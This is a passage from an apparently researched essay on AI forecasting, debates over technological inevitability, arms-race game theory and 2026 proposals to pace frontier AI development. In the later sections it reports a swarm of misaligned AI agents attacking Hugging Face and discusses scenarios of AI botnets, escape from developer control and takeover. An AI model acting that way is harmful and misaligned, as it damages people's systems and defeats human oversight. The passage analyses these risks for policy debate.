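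Pessimism could be self-fulfilling too. In *The CEO's of Broadcom and Intel Say the Quiet Part out Loud*, Richter (2026) reports that the heads of the two chip companies said in October 2026 that finance might be the main constraint on building more data centres. If lenders came to believe, even wrongly, that larger models had stopped improving, developers would have less money for compute and progress would slow. Industry leaders therefore have a financial interest in optimistic forecasts. *Is AI progress slowing down?* attributes the persistence of belief in scaling mainly to their assurances.

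### Separating the forecast from the returns

Saying that scaling laws caused the investment boom is a much stronger claim. The blog post *The Trillion Dollar Chart* argues that the reasoning behind a few scaling charts set off a chain of events that moved trillions of dollars after GPT-4's release. This is plausible but remains conjecture, because investors had other reasons to spend.

Fear of a rival was one reason for investment in AI. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he was very worried about Google's progress in AI. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain "why I want us to do this", and within weeks Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Kaplan and colleagues had not yet published their scaling laws, so their paper can't have caused this investment.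 Baidu's earlier results were already public, but the motive documented in the emails is concern about Google's lead.

Another reason was customer demand. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that sales at Microsoft's cloud division grew 48% in a year and that Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Executives may also keep building to protect their careers, since stopping would mean admitting a very expensive mistake. Eurasia Review's *What Does AI Say About The Hyperscalers' Decision* makes this argument but supports it largely with answers from three chatbots, so this motive is also conjecture.

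Current sales are far too small to justify the spending on their own. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US AI sector would need about $3.55 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10% return, and The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet* reports that the sector now earns a fraction of that. Investors must therefore be relying on a forecast, though not necessarily a scaling law. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, so an investor could have decided to pay for data centres by extrapolating the company's sales, without seeing a loss curve. Even a correct scaling law doesn't guarantee a return. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

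To show that a forecast caused investment, researchers need cases in which the forecast changed but the likely returns did not, as can happen when published work contains a mistake. The 2020 advice on dividing compute was wrong for reasons unrelated to the market. If developers trained models like Gopher on too little text because of that advice, the paper changed how they used their compute, though not necessarily how much they bought. In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates for recent systems downward, although the systems had not changed. If companies had cut their spending plans in response, that would be evidence that the forecast affected investment, but the correction may have been too small to have a detectable effect.

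Internal budgets would be more informative, especially those written before a company had much AI revenue. They might show how much the company planned to spend if scaling continued and how much if scaling stopped. A company that would have spent the same in both cases was not influenced by the scaling law. Researchers could also give professional investors the same financial information but randomly assigned forecasts of AI progress, and compare how much each group would invest. This would measure how individuals respond, but not how a whole market does.

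The shortage of computing capacity currently makes any such effect hard to see. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it expected less from AI. Broadcom's chief executive expects demand to exceed supply until 2029 or 2030. While buyers are waiting for chips, a moderate loss of confidence might only shorten the queue without changing total spending.

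## Is the course of AI development beyond anyone's control?

If enough lenders and customers did lose confidence, spending on AI would fall and progress would probably slow. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that such a setback can't change where development ends up. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The essay is an unusually explicit defence of the claim that AI development is beyond anyone's control, and several writers have replied to it.

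### The argument and its evidence

The essay has four main premises:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and people invent it soon after those exist.
2. Physical constraints and economic incentives usually leave only one efficient way to solve a problem, so societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.
3. If a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute, attempts to prevent it only delay it.
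4. Machines that fully replace human workers are such a technology.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can only choose whether to build these machines sooner or wait for others to build them. They also think full automation would be good for humanity, so they recommend hurrying.

They cite simultaneous discovery as evidence for the first premise. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method of making aluminium that the industry still uses. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

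The evidence offered for the second premise is a comparison of societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, a concept of zero, tax officials and a professional army.

The third premise rests on failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but couldn't stop the spread of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues don't count the limits on nuclear power as a success, because coal and gas can replace it. They consider nuclear weapons a better test,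 since nothing else is as powerful. To them, human cloning looks like a real exception, but its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear, so they can conclude little from one generation of restraint.

To support the fourth premise, they compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

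The blogger Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion with fewer premises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He argues that if AI can ever start improving itself explosively, it eventually will. He thinks that sufficiently frightened people could slow AI down but not stop it completely. In his example, halving the pace of progress would delay the explosion from 2032 to 2037. He quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that a law against such machines would merely ensure that someone else got them first. Smith's argument requires only that such an explosion is possible and that competition never stops, so it would hold even if the order of inventions were not fixed.

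### Does a technology appear as soon as it is possible?

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a single inventor rarely matters much. Without Hall, Héroult would still have produced the same aluminium process in the same year. But both men could draw on the same published chemistry, so their discoveries were not fully independent tests. Cases of simultaneous discovery also include only technologies that somebody invented, so they can't show how often people leave a possible technology undeveloped.

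Some technologies appeared long after they became possible. Weavers had worked for about five thousand years before one of them began using a flying shuttle in 1733. Drago (2025), co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs knew about the wheel but used it only on toys. The Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long but didn't use carts on it. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people can push carts themselves.

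A determinist could answer that handcarts were not useful enough to matter. Drago objects that determinists can always give this answer, because they can judge whether a technology was decisive after seeing whether people built it. Their claim would be testable if they said beforehand which technologies are decisive and how long those can take to appear. Barnett and colleagues name one, full automation, but they give no date by which its absence would prove them wrong.

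The history of language models can support either side. In The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely notes that enough computing power to train GPT-2 existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it. People didn't know whether training such a model was worthwhile. The gap was much longer than the two years before GPT-4.

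The length of the gap depends on what counts as a precondition. GPT-2 was a Transformer, a design Google published only in 2017, two years before GPT-2's release. If the design counts, OpenAI was quick. But if every missing idea counts, the premise means little more than that a technology appears once nothing is missing. It would then not show that the date was beyond anyone's control, because someone could have looked for those ideas earlier.

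### How much of the order is fixed?

In another reply to the Mechanize essay, a colleague of the LessWrong writer senyakk argued that a few people and moments greatly affect history, so societies' paths diverge. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war when he judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it. In *Human agency at stake*, senyakk accepts that a catastrophe could set technology back, but expects societies that survive to converge eventually.

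They also disagree about movable type. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but it had far less effect in China because Chinese uses thousands of characters. The colleague sees this as two societies diverging after the same invention. According to senyakk, they later converged, since digital typography now handles both scripts. Both are right, but on different timescales, and convergence after several centuries is little evidence about whether governments can change AI's course over the next ten years.

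senyakk's own example of a premature invention shows how long such gaps can be. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries, because the engines and life support it needed did not exist.

Drago's best evidence against a fixed order is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it before it could compete with fossil fuels because they wanted an alternative to burning coal. Drago calls this differential technological development, speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The wartime production study by Lafond and colleagues only partly supports this idea, since about half of the fall in costs did not depend on extra demand. Renewable energy is therefore stronger evidence that people can change when a technology becomes competitive than that they can decide whether it ever does.

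He also counts AI as a case. Google chose to publish the Transformer, and wealthy donors funded OpenAI when it was a non-profit that offered them no financial return. These choices probably led to today's systems sooner, but nobody can say by how many years.

### Technologies that people gave up

Barnett and colleagues list cases where control failed, but a fair test also needs cases where it succeeded. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, though he says many need further study. He set out the argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The cases include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In another, from the early 1990s, the American defence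 research agency DARPA ended a ten-year AI programme to develop machines that think and moved the money to more practical computing.

Maas expects lists of technologies that people chose not to pursue to be too short, because projects that nobody built leave few records. The lists can also wrongly include products that people dropped because they were inferior. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to their less masculine image, but petrol cars could also travel much further than the batteries of the time allowed.

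Nuclear weapons are a harder test because their military value is so great. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Many analysts in the 1960s and 1970s feared that every country able to build the bomb would do so, according to Lovely's Guardian article. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. The world's stock of warheads is now less than 20% of its 1986 peak.

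Barnett and colleagues are right that none of this prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, which five countries had before the treaty existed. Many of the governments that gave up their programmes could also rely on American protection as a partial substitute. But if resistance could only delay the spread of such a weapon, far more countries should have it by now. Lovely adds that the United States built the first bomb in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. The historian Philip Zelikow doubts that anyone would necessarily have built one otherwise. No one can test that, but it suggests that funding for a very expensive project may depend on unusual circumstances.

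In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack, without waiting for other countries to do the same. His decision shows that a government can give up a weapon on its own, although biological weapons mattered less to a country with a nuclear arsenal. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them worldwide but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, as Russia admitted in 1992. A ban may therefore fail if countries cannot check whether others are complying.

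| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | The most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | Very high | Much lower | Very high, but falling for any given capability |
| Military value | Very high | Doubtful | Potentially very high |
| Income during development | Little | Little | Large |
| Ease of detection | Fairly good, because of the special materials and plants | Poor, because ordinary laboratories can do the work | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |

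AI resembles nuclear weapons more closely in cost and military value. Training a leading model requires huge numbers of chips from a very concentrated industry, which is why Lovely thinks governments could enforce limits. They could apply the limits only to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single training run. The Mechanize essay's examples are less like AI training, because smugglers could carry the design of a machine and anyone could copy encryption software over the internet. Those cases are more relevant to keeping a finished model from spreading than to preventing a company from training it.

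AI developers sell every generation of their models, whereas an unfinished bomb earns nothing, and this difference supports Barnett and colleagues' position. Maas himself thinks restraint was easier in the past when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, when one institution controlled it and when the public disliked it. In 2022 he considered all of these conditions absent or weaker for AI. Public opinion may have changed since then. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

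### Different kinds of determinism

People in this dispute use "determinism" for several different beliefs. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe distinguished the idea that technology develops largely independently of what people want from the idea that technology shapes society, and a person can hold either idea without the other.

Dafoe also argued that whether such claims are true depends on the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one company over five years will find many decisions that could have gone differently. Over centuries and across many states, competition may cancel out the effects of most such decisions, because societies that adopt useful technologies grow richer and stronger than those that refuse. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism. Barnett and colleagues rely on this mechanism when they predict that any country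 rejecting AI will quickly fall behind.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts the label of technodeterminist but mainly defends the second idea. Growing rice requires shared irrigation, so many people have to cooperate, while wheat suits family farms. Keller thinks such differences shape whole societies. This view makes Keller more worried about AI than the founders of Mechanize are, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well.

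The table shows what each writer considers fixed and what they think people can still change.

| Writer | Fixed | Open to change |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Which technologies people develop, and roughly in what order | The date |
| Smith | An intelligence explosion, if one is possible | The date, by a few years |
| senyakk | The advance towards automation | Who owns the machines and who benefits |
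| Keller | The general direction | The speed and the path |
| Drago | A technology's dependence on earlier ones | Which technologies come first, and what competes with them |
| Lovely | Nothing | Whether and when people build human-level AI |

None of the six claims that people can't change anything. Even Barnett and colleagues, whose essay comes closest to that view, accept that governments can delay or regulate a technology.

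### What a delay changes

Any delay changes a capability trend, so anyone who accepts that AI development can be delayed has accepted a large part of the case that its course can be controlled. In the compute model of Whitfill and colleagues, for instance, slower growth in compute postpones every later level of capability without ruling any out.

Lovely concedes that nobody can know whether humanity will build human-level AI over many millennia, but insists that it matters a great deal whether this happens in 5, 20 or 100 years. Barnett and colleagues also care about the date, since they want to speed up automation for the sake of medical cures and wealth. Drago finds this inconsistent, because people who believe an outcome is inevitable have no need to recruit engineers to bring it about. The objection works against the claim that nothing can be changed, but not against the claim that the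 outcome is inevitable and its date can change. On that second view, it makes sense to recruit engineers, or to try to slow them down.

Smith replies that a delay of a few years would hardly matter. His estimate depends on how soon the explosion would otherwise come and how much people slow progress. Halving the pace would delay an explosion that is 5 years away by 5 years, and one that is 20 years away by 20. The table uses 2032 as the assumed date of the explosion at the present pace.

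| Slowdown begins | Half the present pace | A quarter of the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2037 | 2047 |
| 2030 | 2034 | 2038 |

So the same policy gains much less time if governments wait. Smith is right that a delay alone doesn't make the explosion safe. He expects safety research to fall behind as soon as the explosion starts. If he is right, only work finished beforehand would help, which makes the extra years more valuable if researchers can use them, but nearly worthless otherwise.

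Keller compares AI development with the end of the British Empire. Britain was probably always going to lose its colonies, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Although all three became independent, the way it happened affected their people for generations. Keller also accepts that slowing AI would do some harm, including the deaths of people whom better technology would have saved. That harm is a reason to weigh a delay carefully, but it isn't evidence that nobody can slow AI.

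### What one developer can change, and what all of them can

A company that stops on its own may make almost no difference. Suppose developer A would build a certain system in January 2030, developer B in April and developer C in October, and nobody else could build it before January 2033.

| Who stops | The system arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A only | April 2030 | 3 months |
| B only or C only | January 2030 | None |
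| A and B | October 2030 | 9 months |
| A, B and C | January 2033 | 3 years |

B and C can each truthfully say that stopping alone would change nothing, and A can say that it would change very little. By stopping together, the three could still delay the system by three years. The example assumes that when each developer finishes doesn't depend on the others. But followers learn from the leader, so A's withdrawal would probably slow B and C too, though B might also attract A's investors and staff and finish sooner.

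Barnett and colleagues offer people a choice between hastening the technology and waiting for others to build it. That roughly describes developer B's position, but not that of the three developers together. Kulveit makes a similar criticism in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He agrees that humanity is not well coordinated now, but argues that this could change, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path through the possible technologies. He points to a trend in that direction. The nuclear treaty is an example of such coordination, though it came more than twenty years after the first bomb.

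Some people in the industry now describe the problem the same way. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged developers in November 2026 to reconsider the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thought a good outcome was possible but would probably require the whole industry to change course. 80,000 Hours explains that a company is unlikely to change course first because its rivals could release better models and take its customers, investors and researchers.

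Vinge's warning that someone else will get the technology first applies most directly to a ban by one country. If several governments agree to a ban, the warning applies only to developers outside the agreement or to members who cheat. How much those developers could do depends on whether they can get enough chips and whether the members can detect large training runs. Vinge thought that progress would continue even if every government were terrified of it, because the competitive advantage is so great. That is a prediction about how governments would behave, and the history of arms control includes both a treaty that most countries kept and one that a superpower secretly broke.

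## How are forecasts used to argue for racing and for restraint?

Racing means developing AI faster than one would otherwise choose to because a rival might get ahead. The core of the case for it is Vinge's warning that somebody else will get the technology first. Supporters of restraint usually accept the same forecast of rapid progress but draw the opposite conclusion. The two sides disagree mainly about what rivals would do and what a lead would be worth, so the forecast can't settle the dispute.

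### Two arguments from one forecast

The argument for racing has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will keep improving rapidly, whoever builds it.
2. Whoever gets far enough ahead will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
3. The world would be much worse off if a rival had that advantage.
4. If one side slows down, its rival will carry on at the same pace.
5. Slowing down therefore only hands over the lead.

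The argument for restraint has the same structure:

1. AI will keep improving rapidly unless people deliberately slow it.
2. Methods for controlling and securing AI systems are improving more slowly.
3. Systems that nobody can control would be dangerous whoever owned them.
4. Developers and governments can slow progress if they act together, and researchers can use the extra time to catch up.
5. They should therefore slow it.

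Both sides expect inputs to keep growing by default and performance to improve as a result. They differ on the fourth premise. The racing argument depends on a limited version of the no-control claim, that one party can't slow the others. The restraint argument depends only on the claim that joint action can work. Both claims can be true at once, as they were for the three developers in the earlier example, and a trend line isn't evidence for or against either.

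A steeper trend strengthens the arguments for both racing and restraint. Suppose one country is seven months ahead of its rival. If time horizons double every seven months, its best system has twice the horizon of its rival's. If they double every four months, its horizon is about 3.4 times as long. The lead then matters more, but safety researchers have less time to study each generation of systems.

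In the second premise for racing, the prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* says that advocates of racing want a large American national project to build AI that would provide this advantage. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks see the competition as zero-sum and believe that whoever first reaches something like human-level AI wins.

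Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds this premise "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the leader has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model would outweigh factories, energy, engineers and allies. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the American government would still control it. The argument for racing therefore requires AI that is powerful enough to decide a conflict between great powers but still obedient to whoever built it. AI could be both, but capability trends measure only how powerful it is.

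### Why two cautious developers may race

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to race or slow down for safety work. If there is no disaster, the developer that finishes first gets 10 and the other gets 0. If there is a disaster, both get 0. The chance of disaster is 10% if both slow down, 30% if only one races, and 50% if both race. A developer that races alone always finishes first. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average payoffs, with A's first.

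| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4.5, 4.5 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (7 rather than 4.5) or races (2.5 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2.5, although both would have got 4.5 if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies.

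The game changes if racing is more dangerous, with a 60% chance of disaster if one developer races and 80% if both do. A lone racer now gets 4 and two racers get 1 each. A prefers to slow down if it trusts B to do the same, since 4.5 is more than 4, but it still races if it expects B to race. An inspector who could assure each developer that the other is slowing down might then be enough to prevent a race.

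Alternatively, the risks could stay at their original values while A and B each value the other's success at 6, because both are fairly content to see the other succeed. A then does better by slowing down, whether B slows down (7.2 against 7) or races (4.2 against 4). Whether developers face a dilemma therefore depends on how dangerous they think racing is and how bad they think a rival's success would be.

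### A model of safety in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, extended this reasoning to any number of teams and let each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than giving up safety does.

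A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't care which team succeeds and 1 if a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is δ/n for n teams. The gain and the cost balance when

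s = µ/(e × n)

or at full safety (s = 1) if µ is at least e × n. More teams and more enmity both lower safety, and a larger µ raises it.

Armstrong and colleagues solved two other cases, one in which every team knows only its own capability and one in which all capabilities are public. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
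|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, while a team that knows nothing must choose for the average case. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is

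s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead over the team in second place. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Public knowledge is not always worse than private knowledge, though. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

This result is uncomfortable for anyone who publishes capability trends, because every developer can use an index of the frontier to see how close its rivals are. But the model has no regulator, and its teams can't make agreements. Developers who want to agree on a slower pace need to be able to check on one another, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They also suggest reducing enmity or merging teams, which lowers the risk in most of their cases.

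The model also assumes that making AI safer always slows development. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers have to make their systems safe in some respects to make them useful. For example, a company has a commercial reason to stop its agents from deleting customers' files. It has less commercial reason to take precautions against rare disasters, since customers would not notice that the precautions were missing until a disaster happened.

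### Forecasts in the case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the racing argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated the growth of effective compute since GPT-2 and concluded that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He expected AI systems to then automate AI research and soon far exceed human ability, giving whoever controlled them a decisive military advantage. He wanted the US government to take charge and keep the technology from China. His case for racing also included some restraint, since he wanted the United States to have a large enough lead that it could slow down at the most dangerous point.

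In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued from a different trend, the long decline in AI costs. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap models that came close to the best American ones, many commentators concluded that controls on chip exports had failed. Amodei wrote an essay defending the controls. He told ChinaTalk that he wrote it because these commentators had not been following the field and had mistaken one more step in that decline for something new. The essay argued that companies put the savings into training more capable models, so the number of chips would still determine who led.

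Falling costs are a mixed argument for export controls. They support Amodei's claim about the frontier, but they also let a country with few chips match what the leaders could do a year or two earlier.

Anthropic made the case again in a May 2026 paper about AI leadership in 2028, which set out two scenarios for the United States and China. Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient in frontier AI and attributed America's large lead in compute partly to the export controls. The paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating the controls. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026), Anthropic argued that the United States could lock in an advantage through 2028 by closing loopholes immediately.

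### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter asking the US government for tools to pace automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the letter's site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,386. The signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

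The letter accepts the fourth premise of both arguments. It warns that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control AI systems, but also that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It therefore doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the means to do so if it ever becomes necessary. One signatory cautioned that pacing would work only internationally and could make things worse if done badly.

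In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable misaligned system might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

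This worry combines a forecast that capability will keep rising quickly with an assumption that control methods will not improve much in the same months. METR's assessment two months later supported the claim of faster progress at Anthropic, but not the estimate of 6 to 12 months. Amodei gives no calculation for that estimate.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show behaviour worth studying, so he believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In his plan, AI companies would first give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on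 the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He still accepts the racing argument's claims about the value of a lead, but rejects its conclusion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models (training other models on their output). Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks a country can give up part of its lead to work on safety.

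In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also acknowledges that a company at the front can more easily persuade others to adopt its safety practices, but that its presence there speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies being at the front. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence makes others race too, and that the safety standards it encourages them to match are still far too low.

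### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the call to slow down, explaining that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His explanation contains only the second premise of the racing argument and does not address whether AI systems would stay under control.

His administration has still accepted some of the less restrictive proposals. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with using its Accord on Super Intelligence to back measures similar to embedded evaluators. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord in September, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

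China called the idea in Amodei's essay a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The state-run newspaper Global Times, as quoted by Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Neither objection disputes the forecast. Under Amodei's plan, China would cooperate on safety while the United States keeps China short of chips, so a Chinese official could believe that fast progress is dangerous and still refuse to accept permanent second place.

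It is also unclear what form an agreement would take. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to human-level AI. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

### Would slowing down hand over the lead?

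People who argue for racing assume that China would keep its present pace if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this, arguing that Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow those companies closely.

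The size of this effect determines how long a lead would last. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its pace.

| China's pace afterwards | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 months |
| Three-quarters of its earlier pace | 28 months |
| Half its earlier pace | The lead lasts |

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute, or on their use of AI for research, would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) even lists the effect on China as one of the benefits of American regulation. The essay *America First* discusses whether the United States could pace AI alone, since the case for needing a global agreement assumes that China would otherwise overtake it.

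These arguments considerably weaken the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead, but they don't support a long slowdown. Chinese companies might replace copied methods with their own, and nobody has seen how fast they would progress without more advanced American models to follow. An American slowdown would also slow them less as they caught up.

Another option is to keep developing at full speed but release models later. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but expected research to continue, with companies withholding new capabilities from the public. ChinaTalk argues that such delays would preserve the American lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait for models to learn from. If copying saves Chinese developers six months and American companies hold each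 model six months longer, the delay roughly cancels that gain. Later release would also give outsiders more time, but capabilities inside the companies would keep growing as fast as before, so it would do little about a system that escapes its developer's control during training.

### What came of the proposals by December 2026

Companies acted fastest on giving evaluators access. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators access like an employee's, and METR staff began working inside Anthropic in October. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but finds that neither company has fully delivered on it, because that level of access exposes trade secrets.

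People have found it much harder to agree on the pace itself. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco for pacing AI development, though nobody has defined what that means. He prefers pacing to a pause because he thinks developers would later resume in a worse position, but he warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version of pacing if nobody works out a better one first. By then, several people had proposed specific limits.

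In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose requiring companies to disclose how they use their compute, having auditors check the figures, and capping the share that goes to research on new capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. The developer in their example uses 64% of its compute for such research, so the cap would cut research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the developer's total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently has, research compute would return to its old level after roughly a year. Larsen and Dean expect a one-year delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate a lasting agreement.

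According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a perplexity score that no model may go below until they can understand and monitor its behaviour well enough. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and perplexity is normally the exponential of that loss, so a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI gave scores of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. Ordinary perplexity can't be lower than 1, so the company must be using some other scale.

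A prediction score has an advantage over benchmarks because it doesn't go out of date every few years. But Pachocki concedes that it doesn't measure the tasks people care about, and that reasoning methods can make a system more capable without changing the score. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and keep making its systems more capable through reinforcement learning. Pachocki named no threshold, and developers had made no binding agreement when the proposal appeared.

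On 30 November, Amodei published his principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that they include government power to block unsafe models, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The wait would restrict the use of AI in research, which METR considers the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up.

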